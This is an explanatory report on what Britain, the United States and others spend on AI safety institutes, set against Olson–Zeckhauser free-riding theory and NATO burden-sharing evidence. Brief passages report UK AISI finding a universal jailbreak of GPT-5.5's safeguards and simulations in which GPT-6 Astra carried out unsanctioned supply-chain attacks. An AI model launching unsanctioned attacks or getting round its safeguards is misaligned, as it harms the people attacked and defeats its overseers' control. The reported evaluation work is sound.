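# What states spend on AI safety institutes and international AI risk assessments, relative to their AI capacity

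## What do state AI safety bodies do, and why does it matter who pays for them?

An AI safety body is a public institution that tests advanced AI models or studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and within a year Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and the European Union had set up their own or said they would. Most of these bodies cannot stop a company from releasing a model. They test the models that companies agree to show them, do research and write guidance. Their funding is a small share of national budgets.

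Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports funding of £66m per financial year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets $10m a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), or about an eighth as much. Yet the United States has a far larger economy, and OpenAI, Anthropic and most of the other companies whose models the two bodies test are American. This is the opposite of what the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser predicted in 1966, which was that the largest member of a group pays a disproportionate share of a common good.

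Whether Britain is a real exception depends partly on what its money buys. If it mostly buys things the whole world can use, British taxpayers are covering a cost that Americans could well afford. The spending is much less surprising if it mostly buys expertise and access that stay in Britain.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

UK AISI began as part of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which in 2023 did safety research, looked for uses of AI in the public sector and worked on strengthening the country's AI capabilities. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that only the safety research and evaluations went to the new institute, while the rest stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The two bodies' budgets therefore covered somewhat different work.

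The UK government launched the institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its first task was to set up ways of testing powerful new models, including open-source ones, before their launch, according to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In the founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government described the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and promised to make the institute's work available to the world. This is unusual for a nationally funded body because the intended beneficiaries include all of humanity, not only the taxpayers who fund it.

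The United States announced its own institute at the same summit. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, the US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched an international network to connect the new bodies. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from a Washington think tank, lists its initial members as the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. (Germany and Italy signed the founding statement but were not among the members Washington announced that September.) One hope for the network was that members could divide the work instead of all paying for the same research. But according to CSIS, the founding statement defines no specific goals or mechanisms for collaboration, which leaves each government to decide how much effort to put in.

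Nearly all of these names have since changed. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and is now part of the Cabinet Office. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, which FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* interpreted as a move away from the word "safety" that left the body's main role mostly intact. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By mid-October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This report uses the older name, CAISI, because the US budgets it discusses mostly predate that change. The international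 network has also dropped "safety" from its name. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, now calls the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

### Testing, research, standards and grants

Testing most distinguishes these bodies from ordinary research institutes. A developer gives government evaluators access to a model, often before its public release. The evaluators measure what the model can do in areas such as hacking or biology, try to break its safeguards, and report back. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because when a model refuses a dangerous request, evaluators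 learn little about whether it could have carried it out.

UK AISI ran both kinds of test on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that UK AISI found the model able to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. UK AISI also tested the safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from such abilities, and after six hours of expert effort found a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round them. OpenAI said it had since fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, and OpenAI was free to release the model anyway.

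The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand information from model providers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. This makes it a regulator with a safety unit inside it, so its budget is hard to compare with the others'.

In September 2026, UK AISI published simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute also funds outside research. According to the institute, its Alignment Project had awarded grants to 60 projects by February 2026, and its total funding had reached £27m, including contributions from partners.

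The Americans have been stronger on standards. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a comparative study by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, which found that the United States and the EU had the most detailed plans for setting standards, and that NIST's framework for managing AI risk had influenced Japan's guidelines. None of this binds companies, but a widely adopted standard can save other governments from writing their own.

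### Who benefits from the work

Economists call something a public good if everyone can use it once it exists and one person's use leaves no less for others. If one household on a dark street pays for a lamp, every neighbour can see the pavement, and each neighbour's use leaves no less light for the others. A neighbour who uses the lamp without helping to pay for it is free riding. If every household waits for another to pay, the street may stay dark, even though each would rather pay its share than go without the lamp.

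Some of what AI safety bodies produce can be used by any country, not only the one that paid for it. Once CAISI had published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, a ministry in Nairobi could read it as easily as one in Washington. UK AISI also gives away optstop, an open-source tool that keeps running a test where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough, so evaluators anywhere can spend less on computing.

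Flaws that a safety body reports to developers belong here too, although the public may never see the report. If OpenAI fixes a flaw that British testers found, the fix protects the model's users in every country, as well as people whom somebody might have attacked with it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed in July 2026 that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is some evidence that Britain is paying for work that protects Americans, but the documents contain only what the companies choose to publish, and CAISI may have reported flaws in confidence. A report also protects the public only if the developer acts on it, which outsiders cannot always check, as the GPT-5.5 episode shows.

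Other outputs mostly stay with the government that pays for them. *AI Safety Institutes* points out that findings about a model's abilities are often commercially sensitive or bear on national security, so governments withhold many of them. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings, with evaluators from across the US government taking part. In its recruitment material, the AI Security Institute offers staff pre-release access to several frontier models and work with the Prime Minister's AI adviser, Jade Leung, who is also the institute's chief technology officer. A government that learns early that a new model is good at breaking into networks can start protecting its own. Funding an institute also gives a government staff who understand the technology and can advise it on questions unrelated to the latest test.

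Findings that governments share only with allies fall between the two. The AI Security Institute lists sharing findings with allies among its activities, and the British and American bodies have run tests together. An ally that receives these findings benefits at little cost, while countries outside the arrangement get nothing.

CAISI's stated aims put more weight on national advantage than the British ones do. The focus areas in NIST (2026), a set of slides from March, include supporting the adoption of American AI, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. The current list of functions, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, adds guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a goal that other countries have no particular reason to welcome.

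The payer also decides how much of the work is available to everyone. Transformer reported that the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and the Associated Press found in November that the body had stopped publishing its research. The halt may not have been total, since NIST's site in late November still carried a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. To the extent that publication did stop, the rest of the world got less from the same $10m. A state's budget is therefore only a rough guide to how much others benefit from its spending.

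A small budget also does not show that a state is free riding on purpose. The public record contains no sign that Congress spent little on CAISI because the UK was already testing American models, and some sign of the opposite. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported. Members of both parties wanted to give it more at the time.

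### What counts as a budget

This report compares these bodies by core budget, which is the money a government gives its AI safety body for one named year, in local currency. The core budget excludes computing power supplied in kind, loans, and the budgets of other agencies. The report also separates what a government plans to spend, what a legislature has provided, and what the body ends up spending, which news reports tend to mix up.

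The exclusions make a large difference. UK AISI advertises priority access to more than £1.5bn of computing in Britain's national programmes. That access is valuable, but many others use the same machines, and £1.5bn is more than twenty times the institute's yearly funding, so including it would swamp everything else. Loans distort the figures less. Transformer put CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15m and concluded that UK AISI had almost six times as much, while the Associated Press put CAISI at about one-eighth of the British figure. Most of the gap between the two ratios arises because Transformer added half of a two-year, $10m loan to the $10m that Congress had provided.

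In the American budget process, an authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later, through an appropriation. FedScoop wrote in July 2026 that a bill then before the House "provides" CAISI with $20m a year. The bill would only authorise that sum, so CAISI could not spend any of it until Congress also passed an appropriation. CAISI had received $10m for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before.

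Multi-year totals are probably the most common source of confusion. Governments set budgets over different periods, and ministers announcing a programme have an incentive to give the largest true number. Journalists and researchers then put the announced figures in one column. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, an otherwise useful 2024 comparison from the Centre for Future Generations, did roughly this. It listed £100m for Britain, with funding "secured until 2030", and $10m for the United States for 2024/25. The EU's €46.5m and Singapore's S$50m were set-up money, and Canada's C$50m covered five years.

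Spread evenly over its five years, the Canadian money comes to C$10m a year, which is less than US$10m, although the listed figures make Canada look well ahead of the United States. The British £100m can't be treated as an annual budget or divided by a number of years, because elsewhere the same comparison describes it as an initial investment and mentions a separate commitment to keep yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030.

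In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120m for UK AISI. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the sum without a yearly breakdown. If it all fell in one year, it would nearly triple a budget of £66m. Spread evenly over four years, it would add £30m a year, a little under half of that budget.

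## What does the Olson–Zeckhauser model predict, and on what assumptions?

By the early 1960s many Americans thought their country was paying too much for the defence of Western Europe. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its gross national product (GNP, similar to GDP) on defence, while Belgium spent 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%, even though the European members of NATO were nearer the front line and less able to defend themselves alone. Some people attributed the difference to American virtue and others to European irresponsibility. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked whether national self-interest could explain it without any difference in morals.

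In the Olson–Zeckhauser model, an alliance's defence is a public good for its members. Once NATO has forces that deter a Soviet attack on Germany and France, defending Belgium as well costs almost nothing extra, and Belgium gets the protection whether or not it pays.

### How each ally decides

In the model, each government buys defence until the value of one more unit to its own country equals the unit's cost. It ignores the benefit to its allies and treats the defence they buy as a free addition to its own.

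Olson and Zeckhauser illustrate the model with two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose that, alone, Big Atlantis would buy 10 units of defence and Little Atlantis would buy 4. If they form an alliance and change nothing, both enjoy 14 units, which is more than either thinks worth the price. Big Atlantis cuts back until the total is 10. With 10 units available, Little Atlantis has no reason to buy any, since it did not think a fifth unit worth the money. In the only stable outcome, Big Atlantis buys all 10.

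This simple version ignores that free defence in effect makes a country richer, and that the country may spend part of the gain on more defence. Taking this into account makes the outcome less extreme but doesn't remove the imbalance. Suppose Big Atlantis is twice the size of Little Atlantis, with the same tastes and the same income per person, and pays twice as much for defence. Both countries enjoy the same total amount of defence, so one more unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis. But the unit costs both of them the same, so either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less.

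The model predicts that the larger members of a group will pay a disproportionate share of the cost of a common good. Economists now call this the exploitation hypothesis, which is a bit unfair to the small countries. Olson and Zeckhauser called the shares "disproportionate", and they argued that lecturing the smaller allies would be useless because their low contributions were firmly in their national interest.

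The model also predicts that the group as a whole will buy too little, because nobody counts the benefits to the others.

### A worked example

The 1966 paper argues with diagrams, while a later textbook version takes only a few lines of algebra. The textbook version fits within the general model of voluntary contributions in Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), which Ley's *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1996) presents geometrically.

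A member has income w, and the other members together supply an amount R of the public good. The member contributes g, keeps w − g for everything else, and enjoys a total of g + R. A weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares about the public good relative to everything else. With a standard textbook form of preferences (Cobb–Douglas), the member chooses g to maximise

(1 − a)·log(w − g) + a·log(g + R)

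One more unit of g brings a gain of a/(g + R) and a loss of (1 − a)/(w − g). Setting these equal and solving for g gives the best contribution:

g = a·w − (1 − a)·R

If this is negative, the member contributes nothing. When others supply nothing (R = 0), a member spends the share a of its income. It cuts its own contribution by 1 − a for every unit that others supply.

Suppose two members have incomes of 100 and 50, and both have a = 0.6. Alone, each would spend 60% of its income on the good. Together, the larger member wants to pay 60 minus 0.4 times the smaller one's contribution, and the smaller one wants to pay 30 minus 0.4 times the larger one's. Both conditions hold only when the larger member pays about 57.1 and the smaller one about 7.1. If they care less about the good, with a = 0.4, the larger member pays 40 and the smaller one pays nothing.

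| Weight on the public good | Larger member pays (income 100) | Smaller member pays (income 50) | Total | Efficient total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.6 | 57.1 (57% of income) | 7.1 (14% of income) | 64.3 | 90 |
| a = 0.4 | 40 (40% of income) | 0 | 40 | 60 |

The efficient total is the amount at which the two members' combined benefit from one more unit equals its cost. In both cases, the members fall short of it by about 30% or more.

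Shifting a little income between the members changes how much each contributes but not the total. If the larger member gives 5 to the smaller one, their contributions become 52.1 and 12.1, and the total is still 64.3. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed that this holds generally for small redistributions among contributors. Larger redistributions can change who contributes, which also changes the total.

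With equal weights, the smaller member contributes only if its income is more than 1 − a times the larger member's. For goods that take up a small share of income, this means the smaller member contributes only if its income nearly matches the larger's. If every NATO member in 1964 had had a weight of 0.09, to match American defence spending, only an ally with more than 91% of American GNP would have paid anything. Germany, the next largest, had 16%. Yet all 14 countries in the paper's data had defence budgets, so the textbook version, taken literally, is badly wrong about NATO. Budgets for AI safety bodies are a far smaller share of GDP than defence is, so a literal reading would require incomes to be even closer before the smaller member contributed.

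### What "larger" means

Olson and Zeckhauser define the "larger" members as those that place a higher absolute value on the public good, rather than those with a higher GDP. National income is a reasonable proxy because a rich country has more to protect, so it will usually value defence more in absolute terms. But a country may also value defence highly because it borders the enemy, has long frontiers or has a strongly anti-communist public. In a longer version of the paper for RAND, the American research organisation, Olson and Zeckhauser note that a country's GNP often won't correspond one to one with its valuation of the good.

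If the incomes are still 100 and 50, but the richer member has a weight of 0.4 and the poorer one 0.7, the poorer member now pays about 28 and the richer one about 23. Someone who looked only at incomes would think this refuted the theory, but both members are behaving as the model predicts.

The theory can't be tested if we infer how much members value the good from their spending, because any pattern of spending would then fit. Testing it requires a measure, independent of spending, of how much each member values the good. GDP is one such measure, though a crude one.

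"Disproportionate" has a similar problem. In the theory, it means that a member's share of the costs exceeds its share of the benefits. Nobody has a good way to measure the benefits, so the tests compare spending with national income instead.

### The assumptions

The prediction depends on several assumptions:

- The good is a pure public good within the group.
- Members have similar tastes, so that differences in income drive the differences in valuation.
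- Each member chooses independently and takes the others' spending as given, without bargaining.
- Contributing has no side benefits for the payer. When Portugal raised troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, it may have strengthened NATO as well, but that was not why it paid. (Economists call such cases joint products.)
- A unit of the good costs every member the same, however many units it buys.

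Olson and Zeckhauser knew that none of these assumptions was strictly true. They thought the cost assumption made the model understate how much small allies would contribute, because a small country can raise its first few battalions cheaply.

Olson and Zeckhauser were less worried about bargaining. The United States could threaten to disarm unless its allies paid more, but nobody would believe it, because a Soviet conquest would be irreversible. Even where bargaining is possible, they argued, the small ally usually has the advantage, because the large ally values its own forces too much to withdraw them and can gain only a modest addition from a small country. This seems right for alliances facing an invasion. It is less obvious for common goods whose absence would do only recoverable harm, since a large member could safely withhold its contribution for a year to pressure the others to contribute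 more.

If distrust or private quarrels among members give them side benefits from military spending, they spend more, and the alliance as a whole ends up with larger forces. Olson and Zeckhauser warned the United States not to hope for too much unity with its allies, since "It might prove extremely expensive."

The model's predictions can also fail when contributors have other motives. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision*, a set of lecture slides from 2017, gives the example of "warm glow", the enjoyment people get from contributing itself. Someone who contributes for the warm glow has less reason to stop when others contribute.

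One of the two exceptions the paper allows to its rule is all-out war, when a country may put everything it gains from an ally's help into more defence. Britain, for example, did not cut its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as the United States mobilised.

The other exception is cost sharing. If members agree in advance that each will pay a fixed percentage of every additional unit, a small member that wants more of the good no longer has to pay the full price of the extra units. NATO paid for its shared depots and pipelines this way. According to the paper's data for 1960, the United States had about 63% of the combined national income of 14 members and 74% of their military budgets, but paid only 37% of these infrastructure costs. Norway had 0.5% of the income and paid 2.2%. The comparison is imperfect because the facilities were in continental Europe and became the property of the host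 countries, but it suggests that the payment rules can matter more than the size of the members.

### The original evidence

For their main test, Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members, excluding Iceland, by their GNP in 1964 and by the share of it they spent on defence. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.490. This was significant at the 5% level on a one-tailed test, which looks only for a relationship in the predicted direction, but would not have been on a two-tailed test. Data for 1960 gave a correlation of 0.635. The relationship remained when income per person was held constant, so the larger members did not spend a higher share simply because they were richer per person.

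With only 14 countries, a single country can change the result substantially. Recalculated from the paper's ranks, the 1964 figure rises to 0.73 without Portugal, a poor country that spent 7.7% of its GNP on defence. Leaving out the United States lowers it to 0.36, which is no longer significant. The test is therefore better evidence that the United States paid an unusually large share than that bigger allies generally paid more.

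The paper also examined the United Nations. Because a formula set each member's assessment, the paper looked at how much of it each member paid. Among 97 members in 1961, the correlation between a country's GNP and the share of its assessment that it paid was 0.404, significant at the 1% level.

The results for foreign aid were mixed. The correlation between national income and the share of it that went to aid was 0.770 in the 1960 data. In the 1962 data, which covered 12 countries, it was 0.439, just short of significance at the 5% level. Olson and Zeckhauser drew no firm conclusion. They suspected that donors often had private reasons for giving, such as ties to former colonies.

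Even the solid NATO correlation has an explanation other than free riding. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, point out that the United States had troops in 150 countries and interests on almost every continent, while Denmark's interests did not reach much beyond north-west Europe and the North Atlantic. The United States would have spent a larger share of its income on defence than Denmark even if NATO had never existed. The gap in their spending is therefore poor evidence that Denmark was free riding.

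### Later tests on NATO

The correlation also fell over time, from 0.319 in 1960 to 0.099 in 1975, and was not significant after 1967, according to a 1980 study by Sandler and Forbes that Plümper and Neumayer review. The study's figure for 1960 is only half the one in the 1966 paper for that year. The results are therefore sensitive to the data and the method, and the downward trend is more informative than either 1960 figure.

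Sandler and Forbes blamed a change in strategy. In 1967 NATO moved from threatening massive nuclear retaliation to "flexible response", which relied more on weapons that mainly protect the country that owns them. An ally that wanted this protection had to buy its own weapons. In their survey *Economics of alliances*, Sandler and Hartley (2001) likewise conclude that how allies share burdens depends on strategic doctrine, weapons technology, perceived threats and who belongs to the alliance.

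Researchers then moved from correlations to regressions to try to separate the effect of size from other influences. In 1990, Sandler and Murdoch modelled an ally's spending using its income, its allies' spending and Soviet spending. In 1994, Oneal and Diehl added controls for nearby allies' capabilities, recent military disputes and tension between the superpowers. They still found that larger members spent a larger share of GDP on defence over 1950–86. The coefficient on size fell from 0.21 before 1968 to 0.05 afterwards but remained statistically significant. Plümper and Neumayer object that counting recent disputes poorly captures the cost of global interests, because most military spending is meant to prevent fights.

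Palmer's 1990 findings are harder to reconcile with the basic model. In the algebra above, an ally cuts its contribution when others raise theirs. Palmer found that when the United States raised its spending, NATO's other members raised theirs too, though by less, and the bigger members responded more strongly than the smaller ones. This fits a model in which allies bargain over many years. Such a model keeps part of the exploitation hypothesis but drops the assumption that each ally chooses independently.

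Plümper and Neumayer tried to avoid the problem of global interests by looking at the growth of military budgets instead of their level. They studied 12 allies of the United States from 1956 to 1988. For each ally, they estimated how much its spending grew when American spending grew, and how much it grew when Soviet spending was growing faster than American spending. They called an ally a free rider if the two estimates added up to less than 1. West Germany, for example, hardly responded to American increases (−0.08) but responded strongly to Soviet ones (0.71), for a total of 0.63.

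By this definition, every ally except Portugal was a free rider. In one of the five robustness checks, which excluded the main years of the Vietnam War, West Germany was not a free rider either. The degree of free riding barely correlated with GDP (r = 0.10, p = 0.76), and Britain, one of the largest of the 12 economies, had the lowest total, at −0.36. Free riding correlated more strongly with geography. Excluding Portugal, allies that bordered a Warsaw Pact country, or were within 150 miles of one by sea, free-rode less (r = −0.72, p = 0.01).

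The paper says that this "flatly contradicts" the idea that smaller allies free-ride more, but the evidence is too weak to support that. With only 12 countries, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.6, so there could be a substantial effect in either direction. The method also favours countries that started low. As the paper acknowledges, an ally that had always spent little could look good by matching everyone else's growth. Britain began with a large military budget and was giving up an empire, so its spending would probably have grown slowly whatever the superpowers did. The United States is not among the 12, so the result can't be used to judge whether the largest member paid too much.

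More recent data still provide some support for the original prediction. Hillison (2009), a doctoral dissertation on NATO's enlargement, found that large members carried more of the burden than small ones in military spending and in aircraft for NATO missions. Troop contributions depended on the mix of public and private benefits.

*An expanded investigation of alliance security free riding*, a paper in the journal Global Policy, also counts peacekeeping, global health spending and development aid as contributions to security. It reports that some of these contributions encourage free riding on allies and others discourage it. A country can therefore appear to free ride on one type of spending while contributing generously to another.

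Low spending can also be part of a deal. Lanoszka's *Do Allies Really Free Ride* argues that America's allies did not set out to free ride during the Cold War. If the Europeans appear to be doing so now, it argues, that is because they agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons as part of a grand bargain with Washington. On this view, a defence budget does not count much of what an ally has given up.

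### Other alliances

Almost all of this evidence comes from one alliance with one dominant member. *The likelihood of local allies free-riding* (Elias, 2017) examines 144 requests the United States made to its local partners in the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The partners free-rode 45% of the time, depending on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefits. This supports the idea that allies free-ride on public goods, but it doesn't test the effect of size, since the United States was the larger partner in every case.

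*Brothers in Arms* (2010), a laboratory experiment on alliances in conflict, found much less free riding than the standard theory predicts, even though the participants had no direct contact and did not play repeatedly. This solidarity could disappear quickly once there was no outside enemy. Unlike the participants, governments answer to taxpayers and legislatures, so the experiment is weak evidence of how finance ministries behave.

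The political scientist Josh Alley ran the broadest test of the size prediction. PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?* reports that he examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, measured each state's economic weight by its share of the alliance's GDP, and found little evidence that members with small shares free-ride. His research group, Statecraft Lab (2021), suggests that alliance security may be less of a public good than the theory assumes, or that members may bargain over who pays. Alley's sample is far larger than any NATO study's and doesn't depend on the United States, so his finding deserves more weight as a guide to groups in general. It also makes a group whose largest member doesn't pay the largest share less surprising than the 1966 paper would suggest.

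## How much does Britain spend, on what, and for what stated reasons?

Britain seems to spend more on AI safety than the far larger United States. The government planned to spend £66m on UK AISI from April 2025 to March 2026, then £60m a year until 2030. In October 2026 it announced another £120m.

### From £100m to £60m a year

The government gave the taskforce that preceded UK AISI an initial £100m in April 2023, with no fixed yearly rate of spending. UK AISI took over only the taskforce's safety work, so the £100m also paid for work the institute does not do.

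In June 2025 Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, published a Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that she pledged £240m for UK AISI. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, this was part of £2bn for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

DSIT (2025), the science department that ran the institute at the time, published the yearly figures that October in its research budgets up to 2029/30. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures and show what each sum would be worth in 2025/26 prices if inflation ran at 2% or 3% a year.

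| Financial year | Planned budget | Real value at 2% inflation | Real value at 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m | £66m | £66m |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £58.8m | £58.3m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £57.7m | £56.6m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £56.5m | £54.9m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £55.4m | £53.3m |

The £240m was four years at £60m, which is 9% less per year than the institute was already getting. By 2029/30 the real cut would have been 16% at 2% inflation and 19% at 3%. The higher rate may be closer to the truth. Healey (2026), in *Budget 2026 speech*, said that inflation had risen instead of falling to the 2% target as expected, because of higher oil and gas prices. (The Treasury usually adjusts public spending with a broader price index than the one behind that target, so the two won't match exactly.)

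DSIT described the £60m as funding to "maintain current operations", even though it is less than the £66m budgeted for 2025/26. The 2025/26 budget may have included some one-off costs, but DSIT gave no reason for the drop. Keeping the budget at £66m in 2025/26 prices would have cost £277m to £284m over the four years, £37m to £44m more than planned.

A year before the October 2026 increase, the government was planning to cut UK AISI's budget while DSIT's total research budget grew in real terms. The research budget was to total £58.5bn over the four years, of which UK AISI's share was about 0.4%. Of the nine organisations and programmes that DSIT listed, only UK AISI and Britain's contribution to EU programmes had a lower budget in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. DSIT expected the EU contribution to fall because of the winding down of a guarantee scheme and a correction mechanism in Britain's agreement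 with the EU. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, was to rise from £184m to £400m.

### Planned and actual spending

In a memorandum to Parliament, DSIT (2026) raised the institute's research budget for 2025/26 to £69.0m, £3.0m above the original plan. This is the closest available figure to actual spending that year. DSIT published it in February 2026, with less than two months of the financial year left, so the institute probably spent close to that amount. But DSIT cautioned that its research figures were not a firm spending commitment, and only the final accounts can show what the institute spent.

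DSIT recorded no research spending by UK AISI for 2024/25 because, it said, the institute began at the start of 2025/26. That can only be true for accounting purposes, since the institute had existed under its old name since November 2023. Its earlier costs were presumably recorded under other headings.

The government had earlier promised to keep the institute's yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030, but readers can't tell from DSIT's figures whether £60m a year keeps that promise. The institute's spending may become harder to track, because UK AISI has since moved to the Cabinet Office and its budget may move to that department's accounts too.

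Both of DSIT's figures for the institute, £69.0m and £66m, cover only research and development. If the department also pays for things like office space and personnel services from other budgets, the institute's full running cost is somewhat higher.

### The extra £120m

On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced "an additional £120 million investment" in UK AISI. John Healey, the new Chancellor, included the money in his Budget four days later. The money appears to be new. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), techUK, the technology industry's trade association, counted AI security among the areas getting new money, while noting that the Budget only repackaged existing money for quantum technology.

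In its announcement, the Treasury doesn't say how many years the £120m covers, although it promises £10m "per year" for studying how AI will change jobs and industry. The Budget summaries by techUK and by the trade magazine Professional Security (2026) also give only the total.

In its breakdown of the Budget, techUK lists £23m for an AI Economics Institute. If this is the same work on jobs and industry, the money would last a little over two years at £10m a year, and the rest of the package may run for a similarly short time. This is weak evidence, because the Treasury could easily have set different periods for different items.

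The table shows two plausible ways the new money could be spread over the years. Both are calculations that assume equal yearly amounts on top of the planned £60m.

| Years the £120m might cover | Extra per year | Total per year | Compared with £66m in 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four (2026/27 to 2029/30) | £30m | £90m | 36% more |
| Two (2027/28 and 2028/29) | £60m | £120m | 82% more |

The four-year spread matches DSIT's existing plan. The two-year spread starts with the first full financial year after the Budget and ends with 2028/29, the last year for which the 2025 Spending Review set day-to-day budgets.

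Whether the £120m is spread over two years or four, UK AISI's budget would grow in real terms, though by less than the headline figure suggests. About a third of the £120m would only make up for the shortfall in the earlier plan. If the money is spread over four years and inflation is 3%, the £90m budget in 2029/30 would be worth about £80m in 2025/26 prices, roughly a fifth more than the institute's 2025/26 budget. If it is spread over two years, the budget would fall back to £60m in 2029/30 unless the government renewed the funding. Healey has promised another Spending Review for 2027, which could change all of these figures.

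The safest figure for comparing Britain with other countries is £66m for 2025/26, because it is close to the revised budget of £69m and doesn't depend on guessing how the government will spread the new money.

### Staff, grants and computing

DSIT publishes one figure for the whole institute, with no split between salaries, computing and grants. The budget therefore doesn't show how much is spent on testing, or whether any of the money supports the International AI Safety Report.

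The institute has said that it employs more than 100 technical staff. Its £66m budget would come to £660,000 for each of 100 people, far more than the British civil service normally pays anyone. Even with 200 technical staff, their salaries would probably account for well under half of the budget. The rest has to cover other employees, computing, outside contractors and research grants.

The Alignment Project, the clearest example of the grants, funds research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. It started in July 2025 with about £15m. Its partners included Canada's institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and by February 2026 the total had reached £27m for 60 projects, an average of at most £450,000 per project.

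Adding the project's full £27m to the institute's £66m would overstate Britain's core budget, because the £27m includes partners' contributions, covers more than one year, and may include British money already counted in the £66m. Anthropic and OpenAI help to fund the project, which is a little awkward because the institute that leads it also tests their models. This seems unlikely to affect the test results, since the sums are tiny for these companies and the grants go to outside researchers. But a government that wanted a fully independent tester could pay for the grants itself.

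Computing is harder to value. UK AISI has priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers including Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The 2025 Spending Review also included money to expand this resource twentyfold, according to Civil Service World. Pinsent Masons reported a separate pledge of up to £750m for a supercomputer at Edinburgh University, which the government said would serve scientists in all British universities.

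The value of this access to UK AISI depends on how much machine time it uses. If the £1.5bn of computing that the institute advertises lasts five years, it is worth £300m a year. Using 1% of the time would then be worth £3m a year, and using 10% would be worth £30m, almost half of the institute's core budget. These percentages are only illustrations, but leaving out computing provided in kind could make British spending look a good deal lower than it is.

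### Other money in the same Budget

The £120m was part of a much larger package, and several of the other items are easy to confuse with it. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, an article for the London business newspaper City AM, put the whole package at more than £700m for AI safety and British technology firms. These are the security items:

| Item | Amount | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing, research and technical standards |
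| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £100m for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £65m for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Detecting and responding to AI systems that escape their intended controls |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI agents in cyber defence, with a £25m fund for British innovators |
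| Cyber security in public services | £24m | Protecting hospitals, schools and local authorities |

Some reports also list £154m for strengthening cyber defences. This looks like the sum of the last three rows, so adding it would count that money twice. If so, the security items total £479m, of which UK AISI gets a quarter.

OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200m in model credits, which are free use of their models up to a set value. The lab can't use the credits to pay salaries or buy equipment, and running a model normally costs a company less than it charges its customers. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* described the lab as "backed by up to £200 million" from the two companies, which makes the credits sound like cash. Adding them to the rest would give a British AI safety budget of £679m, about ten times what UK AISI received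 in 2025/26, but the credits are not public spending.

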